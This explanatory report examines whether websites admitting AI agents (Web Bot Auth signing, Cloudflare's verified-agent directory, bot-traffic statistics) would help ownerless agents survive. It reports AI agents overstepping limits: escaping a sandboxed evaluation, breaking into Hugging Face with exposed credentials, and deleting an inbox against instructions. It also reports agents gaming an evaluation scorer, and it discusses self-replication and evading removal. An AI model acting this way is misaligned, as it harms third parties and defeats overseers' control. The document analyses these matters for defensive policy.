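# Whether an agent-friendly web makes it easier for ownerless AI agents to operate

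## What is an ownerless AI agent, and what does it need from websites?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It opens web pages, fills in forms, writes and runs code, and sometimes pays for things. An agent usually works for somebody. When a traveller asks an assistant to find a cheap flight, the company that runs the assistant is the agent's *operator*, which others can hold to account for it. The traveller is the *user*, and the airline's website may never receive any information about them.

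Websites long treated automated visitors as a nuisance or a threat, particularly when they tried to open accounts. Some sites now knowingly admit AI agents, and developers have built a few services specially for them. These sites and services make up the *agent-friendly web*. One objection to it is that it will help *ownerless agents*, which are AI agents that no identifiable person or organisation controls and answers for. An ownerless agent would find it easier to sign up, cover its costs and stay online if shops, forums and hosting companies grew used to automated customers. The usual reply is that automated programs have passed as human for years, so they could already use the kinds of sites that are now admitting agents.

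Both arguments depend on which agents count as ownerless, on what those agents would need, and on what one compares the agent-friendly web with.

### Who counts as an owner

*Agents of Chaos* presents case studies of long-running agents, each with its own machine and an owner, defined as "a primary human operator". For commercial agents, the operator and the user are often different parties. In this report, either can be the owner if they can stop the agent or change its instructions, and if a victim, a court or a website could find them and hold them responsible for it.

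A website has only traffic to go on, so it cannot directly observe whether an agent has an owner. When it recognises a visitor as automated but cannot confirm the operator, it is dealing with an *anonymous agent*. The term describes only what the site can confirm, and the agent may well have an owner who has not come forward. Anonymous and ownerless agents are often not the same, but any rule a site writes against ownerless agents will in practice apply to anonymous ones.

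An agent run by a criminal is the hardest case to distinguish from an ownerless agent, because the criminal hides and the victim has nobody to sue. But somebody still controls the agent, and investigators could in principle identify that person. An arrest would probably end the operation. A criminal can also provide a person whenever a website requires one to answer a phone call, show a face to a camera or open a bank account. An ownerless agent would have to hire or deceive someone to do these things.

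Agents with careless owners are easier to distinguish from ownerless ones. Goldman (2026) reported that agents belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, deleted her inbox after ignoring instructions to ask first. Yue ran to the computer in her home to stop them. This was a case of carelessness because the agents had an owner with a reason to stop them and a computer where she could do it. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) collects other cases from the same year, including an Australian gym-goer who lost a place on a waiting list to somebody else's AI assistant and a swarm of open-source agents that took 2,500 personnel records from a government in the Asia-Pacific. Furze concludes that none of them involved a rogue AI.

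### The Hugging Face intrusion

The third case that people confuse with ownerlessness is an agent that has escaped its developer's control but can still be traced to that developer. The best-documented example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, which the company ran with its usual safeguards reduced and in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. From July 8, agents got out through a flaw in an internal service for installing software. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed, and between July 11 and 13 they used these and further flaws to take over parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

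Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, played a smaller part. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

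For several days nobody at OpenAI knew that these agents were OpenAI's. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, mentions a report to law enforcement. According to OpenAI's later technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The connection emerged on July 20, when OpenAI staff following up an internal alert from the day before found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up, and had also found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. OpenAI publicly disclosed the connection on July 21, had reportedly shut down all work with the model family by July 23, and found and shut down one leftover version on July 29.

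For about nine days after the first intrusion, the agents were anonymous for practical purposes, but they were never ownerless. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could switch them off and did. The company accurately describes the episode as one of "dangerous actions that no human directed", but an agent can act without direction and still have an owner. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade calls the break-in an example of negligence, which implies that somebody was responsible.

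Other incidents in 2026 were similar. Thousands of agents used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers hunting for more such sites. Nolan, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (2026), put the number of sites at 12 or more. Outsiders did much of the tracing, but it again led to OpenAI, which acknowledged the wiki incident. Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the year's escape headlines into four kinds of event and names the companies involved in each.

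### How an agent could lose its owner

The law article *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes three ways an AI system could stop being traceable to anyone: carelessness, deliberate concealment, and behaviour its makers did not plan. In practice, these roughly correspond to someone abandoning an agent, someone releasing it on purpose, and the agent copying itself.

Fagan's example of abandonment is an automated newsletter that gathers articles, mails them to subscribers, collects fees and pays its bills. If the record of who owns it disappears, the software keeps running. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes an agent whose wallet and code live on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can alter. Its owner may die, lose the keys, or be an online collective that gradually dissolves. The agent runs until its wallet is empty, and resumes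 if anyone refills it. The piece is openly speculative and centres on a fictional technical standard dated 2035, but an early form of the problem already exists inside companies. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with the identities of software, warns of "orphaned" agents that keep live access to data after the team that built them has moved on. These agents are not ownerless yet, because the company is still responsible for them.

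Abandonment alone is unlikely to produce a lasting ownerless agent. An ordinary agent depends on someone's payment card and language model subscription, and it stops when either lapses, so it needs an income to keep running without its owner.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that a developer could "launch and detach". A self-sovereign agent works without supervision, acquires and spends its own resources, moves or copies itself between computers, and adapts when conditions change. A developer might release one for profit or as an experiment. Fagan adds a tax motive, because income that nobody can trace to an owner is hard to tax.

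Agents built for profit, though, tend to still have an owner. Qu and colleagues compare arrangements in which the agent's copies share a wallet with the developer, pay the developer a portion of their surplus, or keep everything. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers profit from them. An agent that pays its developer has a beneficiary, and a developer who shares its wallet can also cut off its funds. Such an agent is closer to the criminal's agent than to an ownerless one, even if the developer is well hidden. Only an agent that keeps everything clearly fits the definition of ownerless.

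Safety researchers worry most about agents that become ownerless by copying themselves. In the Associated Press story on internet takeover that ABC News republished, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology, describes how an agent might run on a cloud provider's hardware, either by paying for it or by hiding on a machine whose owner does not notice. In his account, the original developer could then no longer unplug it. An agent built on a commercial model needs to copy only its instructions and memory, because it can keep calling the model over the internet, but the model's provider can still cut it off. An agent that carries its own copy of a model escapes that control but needs much more computing power. The law has not settled who would own the copies. Fagan reports the economist Tyler Cowen's view that nobody owns an agent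 which another agent created unprompted, but argues that property law could award such agents to whoever first takes custody of them.

There is no confirmed case of an ownerless agent. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026), Sourbut says AI has broken into systems and out of containment, but that full escape is still hypothetical. Some projects come close to ownerless agents. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to raise money and create successors. Hu and Rong (2026) report in *Sovereign Agents* that even the person who deploys one of these agents cannot shut it down alone. This removes much of the control side of ownership, but the agent still has a deployer. Hu and Fangting cite the project as a real precursor, but write as though the first agent without a deployer has yet to appear. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers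 using programmable money* (2026), researchers built software that rents servers and copies itself without human help after the first launch. They tested it on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market before any full-scale live release.

The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence that ownerless agents don't exist than it seems. To confirm one, an investigator would have to show that nobody owns or controls the agent, and nobody has a reason to investigate an agent that pays its bills and attracts no attention.

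### What it would need from online services

Suppose such an agent did exist. It would need pages to read, accounts, money, computing power, and enough time before somebody removed it.

Pages are the easiest thing for an ownerless agent to get from websites, because prices, job listings and technical documentation are mostly open to any visitor. A page can also contain information its publisher didn't mean to share, such as the exposed Hugging Face credentials.

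Accounts are harder to get, and selling, publishing and messaging usually require one. In *OpenLife* (2026), researchers had six agents try to earn their own keep, and found that people had to create the accounts. The paper explains that "an agent cannot, on its own, obtain an identity, a wallet, or standing". This is too strong a claim about wallets. Qu and colleagues point out that whoever holds the cryptographic key controls a cryptocurrency wallet, and software can generate a key without anyone's permission. Bank accounts are harder to get because banks must establish the customer's legal identity through know-your-customer checks.

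Qu and colleagues say an agent breaks even financially when *R* ≥ *C*, where *R* is the revenue it can expect over some period and *C* is what it spends in that period on model use, other tools, cloud servers, transaction fees, and failed attempts it has to repeat. They cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, but in April 2026 they saw only limited evidence that any agent could support itself for long. Models have improved a good deal since, and evaluators have directly tested whether models can obtain money and servers.

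An ownerless agent can buy computing power from cloud companies, some of which accept cryptocurrency, or steal it. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) mentions a Chinese agent that reportedly diverted the system it was running on to mine cryptocurrency, turning stolen computing power into money.

Time before removal matters because an agent that copies itself does not need any single copy to last. Qu and colleagues write that it survives if new copies start faster than others remove the old ones. If each copy starts another every eight days, for example, the population grows when hosts and websites take ten days on average to remove a copy, but dies out when they take six. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how a modest change in how fast sites react could decide whether the agent survives.

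The Hugging Face agents needed only part of this list. OpenAI was paying for the computing power, so they didn't need to earn money. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts, each on a different service, and had used one as a relay and another for storage. They also used text-sharing sites, screenshot tools and similar utilities without breaking into them.

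### The human-only assumption

Software has trouble getting accounts because sites make the *human-only assumption*. They assume that a legitimate account holder is a person, so they treat automation at sign-up or login as a sign of abuse.

The premise was reasonable because the programs that filled in registration forms by the thousand were mostly sending spam, posting fake reviews or trying stolen passwords. Hardly any honest customers used a program to register, so a site lost little business by blocking everything automated. The controls also took advantage of human limits. One person has a phone number or two, types at a certain speed, and gets tired of solving picture puzzles. A text-message code or a puzzle takes an honest visitor a few seconds, once, while somebody who wants ten thousand accounts has to get through it ten thousand times.

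The assumption never covered the whole web. Sites have long let search engines' crawlers read their pages, and many offer programs an official interface, usually tied to an account that a person or company opened first. Where the assumption did apply, sites could refuse a program simply for being a program, without facing the difficult question of who was behind it or what it was for. These controls would also stop an ownerless agent that failed to pass as human, although nobody designed them with such agents in mind.

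Some customers now send AI agents to shop for them, so a shop that blocks all automation turns away buyers. If it stops blocking, it needs another way to tell good visitors from bad. One option is for operators to sign their agents' requests so that the site can check who sent them.

### What "materially" means

An agent-friendly web does not necessarily help ownerless agents much. Whether it materially lowers barriers for them depends on what the same agents could do if websites had stayed hostile to automation. They could still use every method of disguise that works today, along with hijacked accounts (real people's accounts in someone else's hands) and services that never checked anyone. The right baseline for each need is the easiest route that was already open.

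Suppose an agent spends $30 a day on running costs and needs one new account a day, which it can get on a hostile web for $2 by passing as human. If a friendly site gives it the account for free, its daily costs fall from $32 to $30, which decides survival only for agents that earn between those amounts. Suppose instead that the agent can't pass as human on the only marketplace where it could sell its work. If the marketplace admits agents, this one can start earning and may more than cover its costs. Slower removal can matter too, for example if friendlier rules extend a copy's life from six days to ten and a shrinking population starts to grow as a result. A change is material when it moves agents past break-even or their population from decline to growth, or a good part of the way to either.

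By this standard, the Hugging Face break-in is very weak evidence either way. The agents got in using exposed credentials and software flaws, and would have done so regardless of any website's policy on agents. But they didn't need to earn money or rent servers, so the case cannot show how much a friendlier web would help an agent that did.

The comparison also has to hold the agent's ability fixed. Models are improving while websites are opening up, so a simple before-and-after count would include successes that came from better models rather than from more open websites. The difference can also be negative, because a site that admits agents whose operators it can confirm may become stricter with all the others, which would make the site harder for an ownerless agent to use than before.

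## How does a website recognise and admit an AI agent?

A website that wants to admit some agents and refuse others first has to tell them apart. A visit is a series of requests in HTTP, the format browsers and servers use to exchange pages. Each request comes from a network address and carries headers, which are lines of information about the visitor and what it wants. The site can learn from these requests what name the visitor gives, where it is connecting from and how its software behaves. Some agents now also attach a cryptographic signature, which is much harder to fake.

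### Names, addresses and behaviour

A visitor's software gives its name in a header called User-Agent. Browsers use the header to state their make and version, and search engines' crawlers use it to state their own names. Because the software fills in the header itself, faking it takes one line of code. The header also causes trouble for honest agents. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an agent that drives the Chromium browser may want to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, while also wanting sites to recognise it.

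A network address is harder to fake because the site sends its reply there. Operators can publish a list of the addresses their agents use, and a site can check a visitor against the list or look up which domain the address belongs to. But many agents run on rented cloud servers, where the cloud company owns the addresses and there is little to link an address to the business renting it. An operator can buy its own block of addresses instead, but Meunier and Major describe this as slow, expensive and specialised work, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

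Sites also look for signs of automation. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for a large share of the web, gives requests a bot score, where 1 means definitely automated and 2 to 29 means likely automated. Signs of automation include sending headers in a different order from the browser the visitor claims to be, and failing to run the small programs in web pages. Cloudflare also watches for unusual numbers of failed logins, and lowers the score to 29 when a request seems to come through a residential proxy. One sample rule in its documentation blocks every request to a login page that scores below 30, unless it comes from a bot on Cloudflare's verified list.

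These signs can show that a visitor is automated, but not who runs it or whether it is welcome. Cloudflare's own remote browser service always receives a score of 1. A site that relied on technical traits alone could at best tell people from programs, and most of the programs would be anonymous agents.

A website can't always recognise an AI agent. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, that some agents work inside the customer's own browser or app. The activity looks like that of a logged-in customer on their usual device, and the site may have no way to detect that software is clicking.

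### Signing a request with Web Bot Auth

An agent could prove its identity with a password, but its operator would have to arrange one with every site the agent might visit. Web Bot Auth avoids this by using public-key cryptography. The operator's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that produces signatures and a public key that verifies them. Anyone with the public key can check the signatures but cannot use it to produce new ones.

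The operator keeps the private key secret and puts the public key in a *key directory*, a small file usually kept at a fixed address on the operator's own domain. Cloudflare's setup guide, *Web Bot Auth*, also tells operators to sign the directory so that nobody else can copy it and register in their name.

Suppose a traveller's assistant needs an airline's fares page at noon. Before sending the request, its software combines six items into a short text and signs that text with the private key.

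| Signed item | Value in this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Site's name | The airline's domain | Makes a copied signature useless at other sites |
| Key directory | An address on the assistant company's domain | Shows the airline where to find the public key |
| Creation time | 12:00 | Shows how old the signature is |
| Expiry time | 12:01 | Limits how long anyone could reuse it |
| Key identifier | A short code computed from the public key | Picks the right key from the directory |
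| Tag | "web-bot-auth" | Marks what the signature is for |

The software then sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, a description of what it covers, and the address of the key directory. The airline's server fetches the directory unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the key with the matching identifier. It rebuilds the six-item text from the request it received and checks the signature against that text. If somebody had changed the expiry time to 12:30 on the way, the rebuilt text would differ from the one the assistant signed, and the check would fail. A company such as Cloudflare can do all of this for the airline.

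Meunier and Major distinguish three results. A request is *verified* if the signature and key are good and *invalid* if the check fails. It is *unverified* if the site can't tell, for example because the operator's directory is offline. They recommend leaving unverified requests to the site's ordinary bot controls.

A thief who copied the assistant's headers could not use them on a hotel's site, because the signature covers the airline's name. But the thief could use them on any page of the airline's site until 12:01, because the minimum signature does not cover the page. Operators can prevent most of this reuse by signing the page's address too, and they can also keep signature lifetimes short. The draft recommends no more than 24 hours, and Cloudflare's guide says a minute is often enough.

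### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, the airline knows that somebody with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that this doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request.

The site has to identify the operator from what it knows about the domain that hosts the key directory. If a well-known company has used that domain for years, the airline can be confident that the company's key signed the request. If the domain was registered that morning, the airline can only recognise the same party next time. Verifying an agent means confirming its operator, which takes both a valid signature and a reason to connect the domain with a particular company or person.

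Even a well-known company's signature could come from someone who has stolen its key. The draft provides no way to revoke a stolen key. The company can delete the key from its directory, but a site with a stored copy keeps accepting it until that copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's sample directory.

The signature also doesn't identify the user. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group for Web Bot Auth. The group's charter, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers authenticating the agent and excludes authenticating the end user. Thousands of the assistant's customers may therefore reach the airline under one signature, and if one of them commits fraud, the airline may have to choose between tolerating it and blocking them all. Leaving out the user's identity is partly deliberate. Meunier and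 Major warn that giving each person a key would let sites track people across the web.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published in November, describes how agents act for millions of people while hiding those people from the servers the agents visit, and proposes that companies work on the problem together. One tool is a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). Hashing turns data into a code that is hard to reverse, so the site could presumably recognise a troublesome account without learning whose it is. Someone at the agent's operator would still have to connect the code to a person.

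A signature also doesn't reveal what the agent is trying to do. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the web's new identity systems will show a site who is visiting but not whether to admit them. The same assistant, with the same valid signature, could buy one ticket or reserve fifty seats that nobody will pay for. An agent can include a signed statement of its purpose, but the signature proves only who made the statement.

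A signed request is not evidence that a language model is involved. The IETF group's charter covers search crawlers, web archivers and broken-link checkers as well as AI agents. A company that rents out remote browsers could sign requests the same way whether its customer controls the browser with a language model or a simple script.

A missing signature is even less informative, because most web requests carry none, including those from people using ordinary browsers. Meunier and Major caution that its absence doesn't show whether the sender is human, automated or hiding. Web Bot Auth can help a site recognise operators that want to be recognised, but the site still needs the older signs of automation to spot an anonymous agent.

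### Cloudflare's signed agents

Few sites are likely to research the owner of every domain that sends them a signed request. Cloudflare does some of this research for its customers by keeping a directory of bots it has vetted. In August 2025 it added a category for *signed agents*. Lee's *The age of agents* lists three conditions for inclusion: end users generally direct the agent, the service it runs on signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and it complies with Cloudflare's policy. The first members were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose from the payments company Block, and two remote browser services, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

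The operator of a verified crawler decides what it does, whereas the operator of a signed agent supplies the software and lets customers decide how to use it. OpenAI, for example, uses its crawler GPTBot to fetch and index pages for itself, so it is responsible for both the software and the task. Lee contrasts two Cloudflare products. Cloudflare's remote browser service could only be a signed agent, because customers control it. Its URL Scanner uses that service to inspect web links, but qualified as a verified bot because Cloudflare directs the scanner's traffic and gives it a separate signature.

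Cloudflare merged the two categories on July 1, 2026. Under the rules in its *Verified bots*, crawlers and agents can both be "Verified", and a label records the old distinction. *Direct* means only the operator can send requests as this bot, and *Intermediary* means many end users can. To qualify, a bot must identify itself honestly and must not abuse its access. For example, it must keep its request rate reasonable and obey the file in which a site lists what crawlers may do. A signature is now only one way for a bot to identify itself. Its operator can instead publish its network addresses and use a stable name, so some verified agents may not sign anything.

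Operators apply to join Cloudflare's bot directory through a form in their Cloudflare account. They declare what the bot does, how it uses the content it reads, and whether they run it directly or as an intermediary. Cloudflare's staff used to review every application by hand, but the number of new bots submitted each year has grown about sevenfold since 2023. Laxman's *BotBase for Operators* announced in August 2026 that software now does the first review. The software looks for duplicates, checks that the bot's name is distinctive, and tests whether the claimed signature or address list works. A bot that passes can enter the directory right away, and staff review the doubtful cases. None of the checks Laxman lists establishes the operator's legal identity.

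Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default, but now admits a verified bot only if the site allows its category, such as search or agents.

Cloudflare can remove a bot for breaking the rules, for example if its traffic doesn't match its declared purpose, it has unpatched security flaws, or its listed addresses are also used by other services. Under a later version of the same page, Cloudflare can also revoke the status of every bot an organisation owns or operates if the organisation repeatedly violates the policy, or follows it with one bot but breaks it with another. This gives operators a reason to control their users, since a company could lose access for all its agents because one was badly run.

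### The standard and its adoption in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is in use but is not yet a finished standard. The IETF group planned to submit its authentication method for approval in April 2026 and its operational advice in August, but it adopted the current draft only on September 1. According to the IETF's page for Meunier and Major's document, the draft had not at that time gone to the steering group that approves standards. It expires in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

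Companies have had to build on a draft that keeps changing. Cloudflare's setup guide, which seems to predate the September draft, describes a check that accepts one of the three headers only in an older format. The September draft requires the newer format, so an agent that followed it exactly would fail that check. This is surprising because Meunier works at Cloudflare.

Large companies are joining, though slowly. Major, the draft's other author, works at Google. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reported that Meta had begun signing some requests from its Muse agent around October 12 without announcing it. The bot-detection company DataDome noticed the change and found that few of Muse's requests carried a signature. For now, a site that admitted only signed requests from Muse would turn away most of the agent's real traffic.

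### Who decides which agents get listed

Meunier and Major designed the protocol so that a site and an agent don't need a prior relationship, and anyone with a domain can publish a key without approval. But a valid signature from an unknown domain gives a site little reason to admit the sender. Access therefore depends largely on lists of trusted operators, and a few companies decide who goes on them.

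Agent Community called Cloudflare's programme "centralized and curated" when signed agents were still a separate category. Operators had to apply, satisfy the policy and generate enough traffic, and could lose their listing if their traffic dropped off. Agent Community accepted that this was useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but considered it gatekeeping for the web as a whole. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, so a hobbyist's well-behaved agent making 50 requests a day could not have qualified. The July 2026 criteria don't mention a minimum.

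Cloudflare's own statements support parts of the objection. Lee and Becker write that more than 20% of web domains are behind Cloudflare, and call losing trusted status there "a deterrent with teeth". Laxman reports that operators found the application process opaque, and until August 2026 they had to email support to learn whether anyone had reviewed their bot. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest, because it decides the status of Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which compete with its own remote browser service.

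In an early version of the draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, Meunier (2025) suggested that sites could rely on a public list of agents' keys, but noted that somebody would have to control and govern it. The IETF group's charter commits it to avoiding "architectural bottlenecks" and addressing the effects on the web's openness.

Cloudflare's answer is to let others publish lists too. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a standard card on which an agent states its identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* explains that any organisation could run a registry in a common format, and each site could choose which registries to trust. This would help sites that want to choose, but many site owners will probably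 keep their provider's default, and Cloudflare's list would then remain far more important than a rival's.

A registry that accepted every domain with a working key would be fair to hobbyists, but it would give sites little assurance that anyone answers for the agents on it. Stricter vetting offers more assurance but gives more power to the company doing it. Lee and Becker concede that a system built on trusted identities may not work for users who cannot safely be identified.

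*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for sites to separate wanted from unwanted bots, and to limit their traffic, without tying a request to a specific sender. This would protect the privacy of small operators. But a site that admitted an agent this way could not tell from the agent's requests who was responsible for it.

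## Does legitimate agent traffic give ownerless agents cover?

A website that refuses every program at its sign-up form forces an ownerless agent to pass as human. If the site starts admitting customers' agents, a program filling in the form is no longer suspicious in itself, and an ownerless agent may get in alongside them. This *cover argument* has three premises:

1. Websites used to treat automation at sign-up and login as hostile.
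2. Agents that work for real customers now do the same things on the same pages.
3. Websites cannot refuse all of these agents without losing customers.

If the premises hold, sites will have to let more automation through, and they will refuse hostile agents less often than they used to.

The first premise is that sites were for humans only. PPC Land's *AI agents are now buying things and fraud looks identical* confirms that security teams were long suspicious of machines. But many sites never kept machines out. When DataDome tested 21,491 popular homepages in June 2026, about two-thirds let in every test bot (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). The cover argument therefore applies only to sites that refused automation, because the others have no barrier to lower.

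### When refusing every program stops making sense

Refusing all automated sign-ups can go from a good rule to a bad one without any change in the attackers, if more honest customers start using agents. As an invented example, suppose a site receives 1,000 automated sign-up attempts in a month, and 990 are hostile. Refusing them all is right 99% of the time and turns away 10 honest customers. If another 1,000 customers then send agents to sign up, the same 990 hostile attempts are part of a total of 2,000. Refusing everything is now right only 49.5% of the time and turns away 1,010 honest customers.

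Whether the site drops the rule depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Say an honest customer is worth $20 and a hostile account does $5 of damage. Refusing everyone prevents $4,950 of damage either way. It used to cost the site $200 in lost customers, and now it costs $20,200, so the site should stop. But if each hostile account did $30 of damage, refusing everyone would prevent $29,700 of damage and would still be worthwhile. In general, it pays to refuse all automation when

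*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *v*

where *p* is the hostile share of automated attempts, *h* is the damage from a hostile account and *v* is the value of an honest customer. When 99% of attempts are hostile, refusal pays as long as a hostile account costs the site more than about 1% of what a customer is worth. When 49.5% are hostile, the damage has to be slightly greater than the customer's value.

A site that drops the rule could add a different check. If that check caught 90% of the 990 hostile attempts, 99 would get in. That is worse than before, assuming the old rule caught them all, but much better than no check. The site could also keep refusing unsigned programs if the honest agents signed their requests.

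Arkose Labs sells protection for logins, registrations and checkouts. In its data for July to September 2026, it classified 77.4% of AI agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions from known bots (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). A site that refused every AI agent would therefore have turned away mostly legitimate sessions, but a site that can tell AI agents from known bots can admit the agents and still block the simpler bots. This doesn't help much against an ownerless agent that uses a language model, because it would probably look like the other AI agents.

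Sites still have more reason to refuse programs at sign-up than elsewhere. Arkose identified 70.5% of registration sessions as attempts to create fake accounts. Lagonsin doesn't specify whether the figure covers all registrations or only automated ones, but the conclusion holds in either case.

### How many agents reach login and sign-up pages

Legitimate agents can give ownerless agents cover only if many of them visit the pages where sites used to refuse programs. DataDome's headline figure is nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents in the third quarter of 2026, up 41.5% from the second (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*).

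Most of this traffic gives ownerless agents no cover at a sign-up form. DataDome counts crawlers as AI agents, and two Meta crawlers, which collect pages and don't open accounts, sent 12.4 billion of the third quarter's requests. *Agentic browsers*, in which a language model clicks and types for a user, are a better comparison. Their requests rose from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September, but the September figure was still only about 0.7% of the AI traffic in an average month of that quarter.

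Meta's Muse, a personal agent that controls a browser on a cloud computer, made a third of September's agentic browser requests, even though it became fully available only on September 22. Without Muse, the total still more than tripled, to 38.7 million.

DataDome also found that 8.9% of a sample of Muse's requests went to sensitive pages (login, payment, account creation, shopping cart and form pages). Forms received 81% of those requests, about eight times as many as login pages, so roughly 0.9% of Muse's requests in the sample went to login pages and about 0.8% to account creation, carts and payments combined. A form could be a newsletter subscription or a question to a hotel, so the 8.9% figure greatly overstates how often Muse does things that sites used to reserve for people. Still, if the sample is typical of the 29.1 million requests Muse sent in its first 12 days, about 260,000 of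 them went to login pages.

HUMAN Security, another company that sells bot protection, finds a larger share of agents at login pages. The table combines the company's annual report, *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026), with its May data from PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing* and the July figures from its blog.

| Share of AI agent activity | 2025 | May 2026 | July 2026 |
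|---|---|---|---|
| Product and search pages | 77% | 76.4% | 76% |
| Account pages | 8.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Login and authentication pages | 5% | 5.6% | 7% |
| Checkout and payment pages | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The mix of traffic hardly changed, but the volume grew quickly. Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, reports that HUMAN's count of agent traffic in October was 2.6 times September's and about eight times August's. Product and search pages received 85% of the October requests. Checkout pages received only 1.9%, but the number of checkout requests roughly doubled during the month.

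The share is even higher when counted by visit, since a shopper's agent may load many pages before it logs in once. Cequence, which also sells bot protection, examined 281,627 agent visits across five industries in mid-October. About one in seven involved booking, buying, signing in or managing an account, according to *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026). So legitimate agents do now use these pages, although most visit sites to read and compare.

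AI agents still sent only 1.25% of requests to DataDome's customers' sites from July 2025 to June 2026, Rijo reports. People sent 73.41%, bad bots 15.42%, and good bots such as search crawlers 9.93%. Bad bots sent about 12 requests for every one from an AI agent.

A rough calculation suggests that credential-stuffing requests outnumbered AI agents' requests at login pages by almost 12 to 1. *Credential stuffing*, in which attackers try stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, made up 6.7% of the bad bot traffic, or about 1% of all requests. If 7% of AI requests went to login pages, the share HUMAN found for July, those requests made up about 0.09% of all requests. If a site had refused both kinds, about 92% of the requests it refused would have been attacks. The calculation combines two companies' data and probably overstates the AI agents' share, because DataDome's figure includes crawlers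 that rarely log in.

This balance is changing fast. AI requests to login pages were more than eight times as frequent in June 2026 as in January, and the 12-month data ends before Muse launched. AI traffic in the third quarter was nearly twice the quarterly average for those 12 months, so AI's share of all requests would be around 2% if other traffic stayed level. Bad bots also grew by 124% over the year, so honest agents have to grow faster than bad bots to provide more cover. Honest agents provided little cover on the average login page in early 2026, but there may already be enough of them to hide among on sites that are popular with Muse users.

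### Can websites still refuse agents?

HUMAN Security argues that most agents act for real users and go to a competitor if a site blocks them, so every blocked request risks a lost sale. The company profits when sites try to sort agents instead of refusing them all, but the argument is plausible for product pages. It is weaker for sign-up and payment. In HUMAN Security's data, only 2.2% of agents interacted with carts, checkout or payment, and most commercial agents needed a person to complete the purchase. A shop can therefore let agents browse its catalogue and still require a person to complete the payment. It would lose customers who want to delegate the whole purchase, but far fewer than if it blocked agents everywhere.

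Sites do refuse agents. Fastly, a company that delivers and protects websites, found that its customers blocked only 4% of wanted bot traffic in the third quarter of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). By May 2026, however, HUMAN's figures showed that blocking of AI agents was rising, even in a month when their traffic fell.

Large American banks have gone furthest in restricting outside agents. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October 2026 that the bank would not let in just any outside agent. A spokesperson quoted in Hong's *'You don't want rogue agents'* (2026) said JPMorgan refuses agents it detects using customers' login details, but supports sharing data through approved services if the customer agrees. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab also announced that outside agents could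 not move customers' money. Authorised services can still read balances.

A bank could reasonably refuse all AI agents, even if most of those at its login page were honest. An agent that empties an account does far more damage than one that opens a fake account at a shop, and a customer is unlikely to change banks just because an assistant can't log in. The premise that sites can't refuse agents therefore fails for some of the services where an ownerless agent could do the most harm. It is more likely to hold for shops and travel sites, where refusing agents risks more lost sales and a bad account does less damage.

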